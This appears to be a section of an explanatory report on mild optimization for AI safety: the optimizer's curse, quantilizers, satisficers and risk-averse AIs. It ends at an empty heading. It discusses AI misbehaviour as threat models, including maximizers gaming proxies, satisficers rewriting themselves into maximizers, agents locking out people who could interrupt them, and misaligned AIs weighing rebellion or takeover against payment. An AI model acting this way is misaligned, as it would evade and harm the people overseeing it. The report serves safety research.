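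The studies disagree because they make different assumptions about income. The 2023 model assumes an owner who doesn't mind whether money arrives this year or next, such as someone who can borrow and save freely. Earlier models used one number for dislike of both risk and uneven income, so a risk-averse owner in those models also wants steady income, which is a reason to keep fish for later. Many fishing communities can't borrow freely, so the earlier assumption probably suits them better.

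### Why the option that looks best disappoints

The problem changes when someone compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the resulting error the optimizer's curse. Their simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects, on average, 0.85 more than they get.

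Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2020) derives a general result: estimates can be right on average for every option and still be too high for the option ranked first, because a lucky error helped it rank first. With 30 equally good options, the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed an error in their simulation. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original article, and it is the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate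 falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

### Shrinking the estimates and then maximizing

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates before choosing. Suppose the true values of the options follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ (tau), and the error in each estimate V has a standard deviation of σ. The best guess at an option's true value is then

m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

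which pulls each estimate towards the mean, and pulls harder when the errors are large. In the example with three worthless options, τ is zero, so every estimate shrinks to zero and the disappointment disappears. The analyst has to supply m and τ, which together make up the prior, a description of the options before anyone estimates them. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar article a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn the prior from the set of options itself.

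If every estimate is equally reliable, shrinking the estimates leaves their ranking unchanged, so the decision-maker picks the same option as before but expects less from it. In this case, the curse gives no reason to choose anything but the top scorer.

The choice can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose options are typically worth 5, with a standard deviation of 2. One option is estimated at 10 with a standard error of 5, and another at 8 with a standard error of 1. Their adjusted values are 5.7 and 7.4, so the second option is better. If the prior and the errors are described correctly and the measure includes everything that matters, choosing an option below the highest adjusted value only loses expected value.

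Shrinking estimates towards the average can also make quotas less cautious, because it lowers the quota in good years but raises it in bad ones. If a stock is usually about 500 tonnes and the survey is as uncertain as the stock is variable, an estimate of 800 becomes 650, but an estimate of 200 becomes 350. Edgar and colleagues found that assessments had overstated collapsed stocks about twofold, so raising a low estimate could make a serious error worse.

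*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses another wrong prior, one that is too flat, meaning that it assumes the options differ more than they do. Suppose there are 30 options whose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The top estimate averages about 2.9, and the right adjustment halves it to 1.4. An analyst who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 3 reduces it only to 2.6, which removes a fifth of the bias. That analyst would pass up a safe alternative worth 2 for an option worth 1.4 on average.

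Misjudging the shape of the error distribution can do more damage. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimates are exact except that one in a thousand is 10 too high. An option that scores 9 is almost certainly one of the bad estimates, with a true value of about −1. An analyst who knows the variance of the errors but assumes they follow a bell curve would value it at about 8.2. Picking the highest score among 10,000 options will nearly always select a bad estimate, with a true value of about 1.5 on average. Picking the highest among only 100 gives about 2.3 on average, because there are usually no bad estimates among them. The smaller search does better here, but an analyst who understood the errors could search all 10,000, discard the implausible scores and find an option worth about 3.9.

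This kind of adjustment doesn't help when the measure leaves out a harm. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the optimizer measures happiness perfectly, so there is no error to shrink. The direct remedy is to add the missing harm to the objective, but someone has to know what it is. A quantilizer is meant for cases where nobody knows, and it limits the expected harm by staying close to a trusted set of actions.

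## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the idea, gives the example of an AI system told to win money on the stock market. A maximizer might crash the market along the way because its objective didn't account for crashes. Taylor wanted a design that could find good new strategies but would rarely choose a destructive one.

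A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which gives every available action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It also needs a proxy score U for each action and a fraction q, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. It then chooses in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by U.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their combined probability under D reaches q.
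3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

When q is 0.1, the agent samples from the best tenth of the base distribution D, and when q is 1, it imitates D. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have some probability under D.

### A ceiling on hidden harm

The kept actions have a combined probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. An action that straddles the cut-off gets less than that, and discarded actions get zero. So for every action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

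Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, some harm that the proxy leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives

ΣQ(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × ΣD(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden harm, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden harm of imitating the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore do at most ten times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The designer needs to know only that the base distribution does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

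Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the highest score does 1,000 units of hidden harm while the others do none. An imitator picks the harmful plan once in 1,000 tries, so its expected harm is 1 unit. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the harmful one and an expected harm of 10 units. A maximizer always chooses the harmful plan and does 1,000 units of harm. The quantilizer's expected harm reaches its ceiling here because the harmful plan is among the best 100. If that plan were ranked 101st or lower, the quantilizer would never pick it.

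### Why sample from the top

Among strategies guaranteed to keep expected harm below a given ceiling, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score. Suppose a designer doesn't know how much harm each action does, but wants expected harm to be at most 1/q times that of imitation in every case. All of the harm might come from a single action, and it could be any of them, so the designer can't let any action become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under imitation. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

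This argument depends on the designer having no idea where the harm lies. A designer who suspected only the top-scoring plan would drop it and take the second. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end*, a LessWrong discussion, explains why a standard quantilizer keeps the top-scoring plan. The only assumption is that the proxy is close to the truth on average over the base distribution, so the error could be anywhere. Dropping the top plan would lower the expected score without improving the worst case. If the designer has reason to think the proxy gets worse towards the top faster than this assumption implies, cutting off the highest scores can be better.

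*Another view of quantilizers* reaches the same design from Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy overstates the true value of an action by at most k on average over the base distribution, and the designer wants the best result under the worst pattern of errors that fits this assumption. The answer is a quantilizer for some value of q, or no action at all if even the best quantilizer can't guarantee a positive value. The guaranteed value is

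(average score of the top fraction q) − k/q

Suppose the scores of the 1,000 plans rise evenly from 0.1 to 100, and k is 1, as it is in the example.

| q | Average score | Worst expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.001 (maximizing) | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

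The guarantee is best when q is about 0.14. Lowering q further raises the agent's score very little, while the possible harm rises steeply. But an operator normally sees only the scores, which keep improving as q falls. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, describes this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it adds risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

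### Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee

The proof requires that the hidden cost is never negative, so the proxy may miss harms but not benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyzes the case without this condition. In Carey's framework, true performance is the proxy score plus a hidden value, which may be positive or negative. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, whose hidden value averages at least −k. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations.

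If no action has a hidden value above c, a quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

k/q + c(1 − q)/q

With k at 1 and q at 0.1, the loss is at most 10 when c is zero and at most 100 when c is 10. To see how the loss can reach 100, suppose that 900 of the 1,000 plans each have a hidden benefit of 10, and the other 100, which score highest, each do 100 units of hidden harm. The average hidden value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so imitation looks nearly harmless. But the quantilizer picks only from the 100 harmful plans, so its loss is 100.

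Real decisions may well be like this. According to MIRI, Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value. If people's choices often have large unforeseen consequences, both good and bad, these may roughly cancel out for a system that imitates people, but a quantilizer could keep the bad ones and lose the good ones.

Carey proved that a different strategy has the better guarantee in other circumstances. The table shows the guaranteed value for the same 1,000 plans, with k = 1.

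| What the designer can assume about hidden value | Maximizer | 0.1-quantilizer | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | −900 | 85 | 49 |
| Never below −5, no upper limit | 95 | 90 | 49 |
| Never below −80, no upper limit | 20 | 15 | 49 |
| No limit in either direction | none | none | 49 |

When harm is limited but benefits are not, all of the top 100 plans could do the maximum harm while the benefits of other plans offset it in the average. The quantilizer would then do as much harm as the maximizer and score lower, so the designer should maximize if the maximum harm is small and imitate if it is large. If neither harm nor benefits are limited, only imitation guarantees anything.

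Assuming an upper limit on hidden value seems reasonable for a narrow task whose score counts nearly everything good that could happen. The assumption is much harder to defend for an agent with broad, open-ended goals.

Carey's results also count against a common compromise, in which an agent maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to the demonstrations. Such an agent may settle on a single action. When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, any single action has zero probability under the base distribution, so the possible harm has no limit.

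### Three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a maximizer could exploit.

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The proxy rewards it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward. The proxy is how far it leans forward, which went with better performance when people controlled the robot.
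- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score. The true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

People provided 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. To build each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to copy the fraction q of demonstrations with the best proxy scores, using values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

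The maximizers got high proxy scores but low true rewards in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in each task.

The quantilizers did less well against imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q were not much better than it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so copying everyone avoided the maximizer's failure better than copying the highest scorers did. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, which somewhat overstates these results.

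Video Pinball should have been the most favourable task, because it is the only one whose hidden value has an upper limit, and so the only one where Taylor's guarantee applies. Carey points out that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer and that it learns from a sample of the base distribution. For pinball that sample was small: the top 1% of demonstrations is about four games, compared with about 38 episodes for Hopper. Even the proxy score in pinball did not clearly rise as q fell, which suggests that the networks failed to reproduce the games they were trained to copy. If so, the pinball result is better evidence about training on little data than about the theory.

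Carey also notes that another group of researchers independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model of the world, using the model's predicted performance as the proxy. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that most of the approaches it groups with mild optimization had not yet been tried in frontier AI systems, so it was unclear how much they would reduce performance.

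### Where does a safe base distribution come from?

A quantilizer multiplies any danger already in the base distribution D, so the guarantee is worthless if D is poorly chosen. *Embedded Agency* compares a good base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple without inspecting any. But the survey also raises the question of where anyone would find a distribution that trustworthy.

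Making every possible action equally likely in the base distribution is simple but unsafe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines quantilizers with this uniform base distribution, among other decision rules. If most high-scoring plans for a goal involve gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, a plan chosen at random from them probably will too.

The usual suggestion is to use human behaviour as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers out of language models, proposes training a model on human writing and prompting it to write as a good person who is planning the task. The post concedes that the model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good.

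A learned imitation can also include actions that the person would never take. Suppose the person would never choose some disastrous action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 because its training data doesn't rule the action out. That error hardly matters if the system only imitates, but a 0.001-quantilizer could choose the action up to 10% of the time.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses this problem for systems that training keeps close to an imitation of a trusted person. It finds that staying close to the imitation restrains a system less than staying close to the person's true behaviour would. Its remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which uses several plausible models of the person and gives each action a low probability if any of them does. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system requests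 help from a human. The paper proves that, if the imitator is pessimistic enough, staying close to it restrains a system at least as much as staying close to the person would. In the extreme case, though, the imitator rules out every action, and the human has to do all the work.

A very accurate model of one person may give nearly all the probability to a single action, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose between. A designer could restore some variety by querying the model about slightly different circumstances, such as the same options in another order, or by modeling many people. Either method changes the distribution, so someone would have to check that the new one is still safe.

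The base distribution also has to make it unlikely that the agent will hand its task to a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* warns that a quantilizer has no special reason to stay a quantilizer when it modifies itself or builds other agents. MIRI answers that people rarely delegate decisions to powerful maximizers, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour will rarely do so either. This is plausible for a system that writes letters, but programmers routinely write and run optimizing software, so the base distribution may give little protection when the agent writes code.

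### Two hundred choices in a row

Suppose an agent makes 200 independent choices, each among 1,000 plans of which only the top-ranked one is disastrous. The chance of picking a disastrous plan at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, for the imitator and 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, for the 0.1-quantilizer.

The guarantee still holds. If each disaster adds a separate cost, the quantilizer's expected total is 2,000, still ten times the imitator's 200. But a base distribution that is safe enough for one decision may not be safe enough for 200, and if the first disaster is irreversible, a limit on the average cost offers little protection.

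The guarantee fails when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose two steps are harmless separately but disastrous together, and the base distribution independently takes each 1% of the time, so it takes both once in 10,000 times. If both steps score in the top tenth, an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each step takes each one 10% of the time, and both once in 100. This makes the disaster 100 times as likely, although the limit for a single choice is ten times. Over n steps the multiplier can reach (1/q)ⁿ. To keep it down to ten over 200 steps, the agent would have to choose from the best 98.9% of actions at every step, which is very little optimization.

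An agent could instead rank complete plans and sample one from the top tenth. This restores the tenfold limit, but an agent can rarely plan every action in advance, because it has to react to what happens. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) suggests choosing one step at a time from the distribution over complete plans, with each choice depending on the steps already taken. That would preserve the limit exactly, but to weigh a first step correctly, the agent has to know how many good complete plans begin with it, which is difficult in a long task.

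Vanessa Kosoy developed a version for long sequences in a 2018 post, which appears in LessWrong's index *Mild optimization*. Kosoy's agent moves between a finite number of states, and its actions affect which state comes next. Each state may carry a hidden penalty, and the penalties add up over time. The agent compares how much of its time it would spend in each state with how much a trusted reference policy would spend there, counting earlier time more heavily if the designer wishes. It then maximizes

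(average reward) − η × (largest ratio between the two)

where η is the average hidden penalty that the designer believes the reference policy incurs. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the agent spends 10%, the ratio for that state is ten. Kosoy proved that an algorithm can find the best policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so this kind of quantilization isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

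Kosoy's agent has to know in advance how the world responds to its actions. It also protects against a harmful combination of actions only if the state records those actions. Recording the last 20 yes-or-no decisions takes about a million states, so the method needs a lot of computation when the harm comes from long patterns of actions.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be faulty. Carey notes that the analysis concerns ergodic problems, where an agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent mistakes. The paper also leaves open whether such an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

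### Is a quantilizer only a weaker maximizer?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer that can communicate only a few bits. If plans are drawn at random from the base distribution and put in a numbered list, on average one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so a list several times longer than 1/q almost certainly contains one. Giving its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits, or 3.3 bits for a q of 0.1 and 10 bits for 0.001. A maximizer with slightly more bits than that could pick a plan at least as good. They conclude that anyone who distrusts a maximizer with a short output should distrust a quantilizer too.

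The equivalence concerns how well the two agents score, and it holds only up to a fixed number of extra bits. Each extra bit doubles the factor by which the agent can make a harmful plan more likely, so ten extra bits multiply it by about 1,000. The argument also assumes that the plans are something like computer programs and that the base distribution favours short ones. Under that assumption, "build a powerful maximizer" may be a fairly likely plan, though it could be very unlikely in a distribution of ordinary human actions. The critics are right that q alone guarantees nothing, because its effect depends on D.

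*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a more practical objection. If the base distribution is a language model, a designer can get better plans by asking the model to write as an exceptionally capable person. A quantilizer gets them by drawing many samples and keeping one of the best. Both methods move away from what ordinary people do, so the post argues that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, much as the model itself would. With a very small q, the selected text might come from the model's imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, because finding a plan in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples.

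A commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that search without a generative model, not to make generative models safer, and that this advantage depends on safe training data and a task that doesn't need heavy filtering. The commenter worries more that the data aren't safe, and suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to reduce the computation needed.

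More power does bring more risk, as in the objection, and the 1/q limit implies this too. But asking for a more capable author changes the probabilities of the model's outputs by an unknown amount, and could make some dangerous outputs a million times as likely. With a quantilizer, the designer knows that a q of 0.001 makes no output more than 1,000 times as likely. This limit is useful if dangerous outputs start out rarer than one in a million, but not if they start out at one in a hundred.

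### Setting q from evidence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a useful middle setting. It measures, in bits, how much information the proxy carries about the true objective. Unless that number is astronomically large, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe and does worse than a policy that ignores the proxy. But for any number of bits, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent does better than the status quo, provided some of its available policies are better than others. The result concerns limits on capability in general and doesn't show how to choose q.

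Gillen proposes to calculate the limit from tests of the proxy. The proxy in this scheme gives a range of possible values for each plan, with probabilities, so that a test can measure how well it predicted the true value. The designer tests it on ordinary plans that played no part in its training, and works out an upper limit B on its average error there. By the same argument as before, the average error E on the plans the agent chooses satisfies

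E + C ≤ (B + C)/q

where C is a constant that keeps the error measure from going below zero. The agent then considers every true objective that is consistent with this limit, and chooses the distribution of plans whose worst-case value is highest. A better proxy has a smaller B, so the agent automatically optimizes harder. The result is often a quantilizer, but where the estimates for the highest-scoring plans are too noisy, it discards those plans.

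The best q for the 1,000 plans depends on the measured error. It is about √(k/50), which is 0.14 when k is 1 and 0.28 when k is 4. Theoretical limits on error tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that put the error of a network that reads handwritten digits at up to about 16%, when the true figure was about 1.8%. If k is really 1, a designer who overestimated it ninefold would set q at 0.42, and the guaranteed value would drop from 86 to about 77. Even the worst overestimate only leads to imitation, with a guarantee of 49. An underestimate can lower the guarantee much further. A designer who thought k was 0.001 would set q at about 0.0045, and the guarantee would be about −120.

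Smith and Winkler's alternative is to adjust the estimates and then maximize, which depends on describing the errors correctly. In 2023, in *Soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, an AI Safety Camp team following up Gillen's proposal doubted that anyone could correctly describe the errors in a real agent's beliefs about the true objective. In their simulated example, the Goodhart problem returned when the agent's beliefs were approximate. Mild optimization is meant for agents whose beliefs about their own errors may also be wrong.

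One reader of Gillen's post pointed out that almost any method of restraint is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality matters only if people face that problem. Another thought that developers would always be tempted to let an agent optimize slightly more, and would learn only afterwards that they had gone too far. Gillen hopes that a calculated q will be harder to tamper with than one picked by hand.

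Tests on ordinary plans may also miss the harms that matter most. In the worked example, k is 1 because one plan in 1,000 does 1,000 units of harm. Someone who checked 100 plans at random would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, and might conclude that k was close to zero. They would need about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding the harmful plan.

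## Can an agent be made to stop at good enough?

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, which someone has to find and trust, while a satisficer needs only a standard to meet. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people decide when they lack the time or information to compare every option. Someone selling a house, for example, may set a minimum price and take the first offer that meets it.

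Writers on AI use "satisficer" for at least three designs. Suppose a person asks for 100 paperclips.

- A *threshold agent* looks through plans and accepts the first one whose expected number of paperclips is at least 100.
- A *probability agent* chooses the plan with the best chance of producing at least 100.
- A *capped agent* chooses the plan with the highest expected number, but counts nothing beyond the hundredth paperclip.

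| Plan | Expected paperclips | Chance of at least 100 | Expected paperclips, capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine once (99.9% chance of 110, otherwise none) | 110 | 99.9% | 99.9 |
| Take over every factory in town (99.9999% chance of a million, otherwise none) | 999,999 | 99.9999% | 99.9999 |
| Bet on a long shot (one-in-a-million chance of a billion, otherwise none) | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 |
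| Use up the wire in stock (99 for certain) | 99 | 0% | 99 |

The probability agent and the capped agent both take over the factories. The capped agent gains only about a tenth of a paperclip by doing so, but nothing in its objective counts against the plan. It could also always become a little more certain by recounting the paperclips or by locking out anyone who might interrupt the machine.

Penalizing the agent for effort helps somewhat. If taking over the factories carried a penalty equal to one paperclip, the capped agent would run the machine once and stop. But locking out the staff might use almost no money or electricity, so the penalty would have to cover every kind of harm, and a designer who could assign a penalty to every harm would not need a mild optimizer.

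If only the last two plans were available, the capped agent would make 99 paperclips. The probability agent would choose the long shot, because 99 paperclips are worth nothing to it.

The threshold agent doesn't look for extra certainty. If the first plan it considers is to run the machine once, it does that and stops. But the takeover and the long shot also pass its test. Requiring a 99% chance of success, instead of an expected number, would exclude the long shot but not the takeover. While a maximizer rarely has to break a tie, a threshold agent may have thousands of acceptable plans, so its behaviour depends on the order in which it searches, which the design doesn't specify. LessWrong's index *Satisficer* lists a 2015 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong called "Satisficers' undefined behaviour".

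### Becoming a maximizer

One plan that usually passes the test is to turn into a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, makes the argument for an agent that can rewrite its own code:

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips, and a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. The expected number is therefore at least as high if the agent is a maximizer.
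2. If a satisficer has a strategy that meets its target, it can also meet the target by becoming a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self.
3. When the strategy is complicated, rewriting itself may be the easier route.

Armstrong allows one exception, for a world in which others punish agents for being maximizers.

A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer rewrites itself as a maximizer. The agent has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, which is below its target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect an average of 9, so becoming one meets the target. But the agent could also reach that average by committing in advance to refuse the first offer, without becoming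 a maximizer in everything else it does.

Another reader objected that a satisficer already expecting to meet its target has no reason to change. That is correct, so the title overstates the argument, which shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, not that it would prefer to. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous, unless very careful programming rules this route out. The argument doesn't establish equal danger, because how likely a satisficer is to become a maximizer depends on its search order, but it does show that the threshold offers no protection. The agent might also leave its own code alone and build a second machine to gather resources, which could keep running after the satisficer had stopped.

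One possible fix is to require that the expected number never fall below the target in future. Armstrong replies that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached its target, because then no bad news could lower its estimate.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to add an upper limit, so that an agent with a target of 9 fails if the expected number reaches 11. A maximizer would exceed the limit, so the agent would have a reason not to become one.

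### Passing a target range from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a full decision-making method. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research is a co-author. The user gives the agent an aspiration, which is a range the expected total should fall within. For every situation, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve. It has to compute a maximizing policy to find the highest, but uses that policy only to mark the top of the achievable range.

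Suppose the aspiration is an expected total of 95 to 105 paperclips, and the agent is considering a large machine. Depending on what it does afterwards, it could expect 120 to 220 paperclips with that machine, which is too many. It needs a second option that would make too few, such as a small machine with an expected range of 20 to 90.

1. The agent shifts its aspiration just far enough to fit each option. That gives 120 to 130 for the large machine and 80 to 90 for the small one.
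2. It looks for a mixture that brings the average back to the original range. Choosing the large machine with probability 3/8 and the small one with probability 5/8 gives exactly 95 to 105.
3. It picks at random with those probabilities. Say it picks the large machine and remembers the new aspiration of 120 to 130.
4. The machine is equally likely to run well, after which the agent could expect 150 to 290, or badly, after which it could expect 90 to 150. The middle of the aspiration, 125, was 5% of the way from 120 to 220. The agent now aims 5% of the way up whichever range applies, at 157 or 93, which still averages 125.
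5. It puts as much of the old ten-paperclip width around that point as will fit. Its aspiration becomes 152 to 162 or 90 to 96, and the process starts again.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total will fall in the user's range if some policy can achieve this. They assume that the agent has an exact model of a world with finitely many situations, and that it can never return to a situation it has left. Including the time in the description of each situation meets the last condition, but it creates many more situations to consider.

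The method can also handle several quantities at once. One example in the paper is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most €1 each. For three quantities, the agent needs four reference policies to mark out what is achievable. Preparation time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between situations. After that, the work at each step grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of quantities.

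The tests so far are small. No one has proved how long the search for reference policies takes, so the group ran it on random branching worlds with two actions and two possible outcomes at each step. The number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. Early experiments also suggest that a learning system could approximate the method for a single quantity. Neither set of experiments measured whether the agent was safer than a maximizer.

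An agent can meet its target on average and still miss it by a lot in a single run. In the example, the agent aims for about 157, 93 or 85 paperclips, never 100. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 million paperclips also averages 100. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest favouring actions that keep the total from varying much. A user can also set the aspiration as probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of 100 paperclips and at most a 1% chance of a fire. An agent with a 99.9% chance of success would already meet the first condition, so it would gain nothing by raising that chance to 99.9999%.

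Many actions can satisfy an aspiration, so the group proposes further criteria for choosing among them. One is the "disordering potential" of a situation, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. In a world without chance, this is the natural logarithm of the number of courses of action still open to the agent. A situation with eight courses of action scores about 2.1 and one with 1,000 scores about 6.9, so the agent would favour the first. Another criterion is closeness to a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

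The agent is meant to pick actions at random, with lower-scoring actions more likely, because minimizing these scores would mean optimizing hard again on a new measure. Dima and colleagues regard randomness as a safeguard in itself, because a random adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That holds only if harmful ways of meeting the aspiration are rare. If the aspiration is a range around a trillion paperclips, most ways of meeting it might be harmful.

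The upper limit answers part of Armstrong's argument. Building a machine that makes paperclips endlessly would push the expected total far above the range, so the agent would reject the plan if its model predicted this. The limit would not rule out a helper that made 100 paperclips and did damage the model didn't record.

### Making large gambles unattractive

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill wrote for that research organization, keeps the maximizer and changes what it values. The agent still chooses the option with the highest expected utility, but each extra dollar under its control adds less utility than the one before. The recommended utility function is

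u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. With α at 0.01, a sure $40 has a utility of 0.33 and a coin toss for $100 averages 0.32, so the agent takes the $40. It would still prefer the coin toss to a sure $5. Utility can't exceed 1, and $1,000 already gives 0.99995, so owning the universe is worth hardly more to the agent than owning $1,000.

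The purpose is to make it cheap to pay an AI with unintended goals not to rebel. Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it unlimited resources, and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. With the function above, the AI prefers a payment x that it expects to receive with probability p if

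p(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

When p is 51%, about $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. When p is 90%, about $81 is enough, and when p is 50% or less, no amount is enough. Developers could also pay an AI to reveal its real goals or to do safety research.

With this type of utility function, known as constant absolute risk aversion, the agent's choice between two gambles doesn't depend on how rich it already is, so a trainer can mark its answers without knowing what else it owns or expects. Forethought also argues that a clever AI would have no obvious reason to abandon these preferences, because they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. But if α is too high, the AI becomes so risk-averse that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

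The paperclip problem returns when an AI is very capable. Because its utility has a ceiling, a well-paid agent cares about how certain it is to get a modest sum. If it thinks its payment is 99.9% likely and a takeover is 99.9999% likely to succeed, it will rebel no matter how much its developers offer. Forethought accepts this, and hopes to make deals with earlier, less confident AIs, which could help align later ones.

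In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader objected that this removes warning shots, since AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that an AI giving compelling evidence of its own misalignment in return for payment would have a similar effect without the damage. A paid confession may persuade fewer people than a failed attack, though, especially if they suspect the AI made it up for the money. Another reader thought diminishing returns would stop AIs from using up the world's resources to make sure a task was complete, but the capped agent keeps checking even though it gains nothing from paperclips after the hundredth.

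Risk aversion also makes the agent weigh losses very heavily. The utility function flattens for gains but falls faster and faster for losses, and a debt of $500 has a utility of about −147. Starting with no money, the agent would refuse a 99% chance of unlimited wealth if the other 1% meant owing $500. According to Forethought, a similarly risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny added risk of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. The proposal therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.

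Payment works best when the payer can recognize good work, but alignment research is hard to judge. Forethought suggests audits, debates between AIs, and promising to pay once people can assess the result. In the example, waiting five years would raise the necessary offer from $394 to $633. All of this depends on the AI trusting the people who make the promise.

### Training risk aversion

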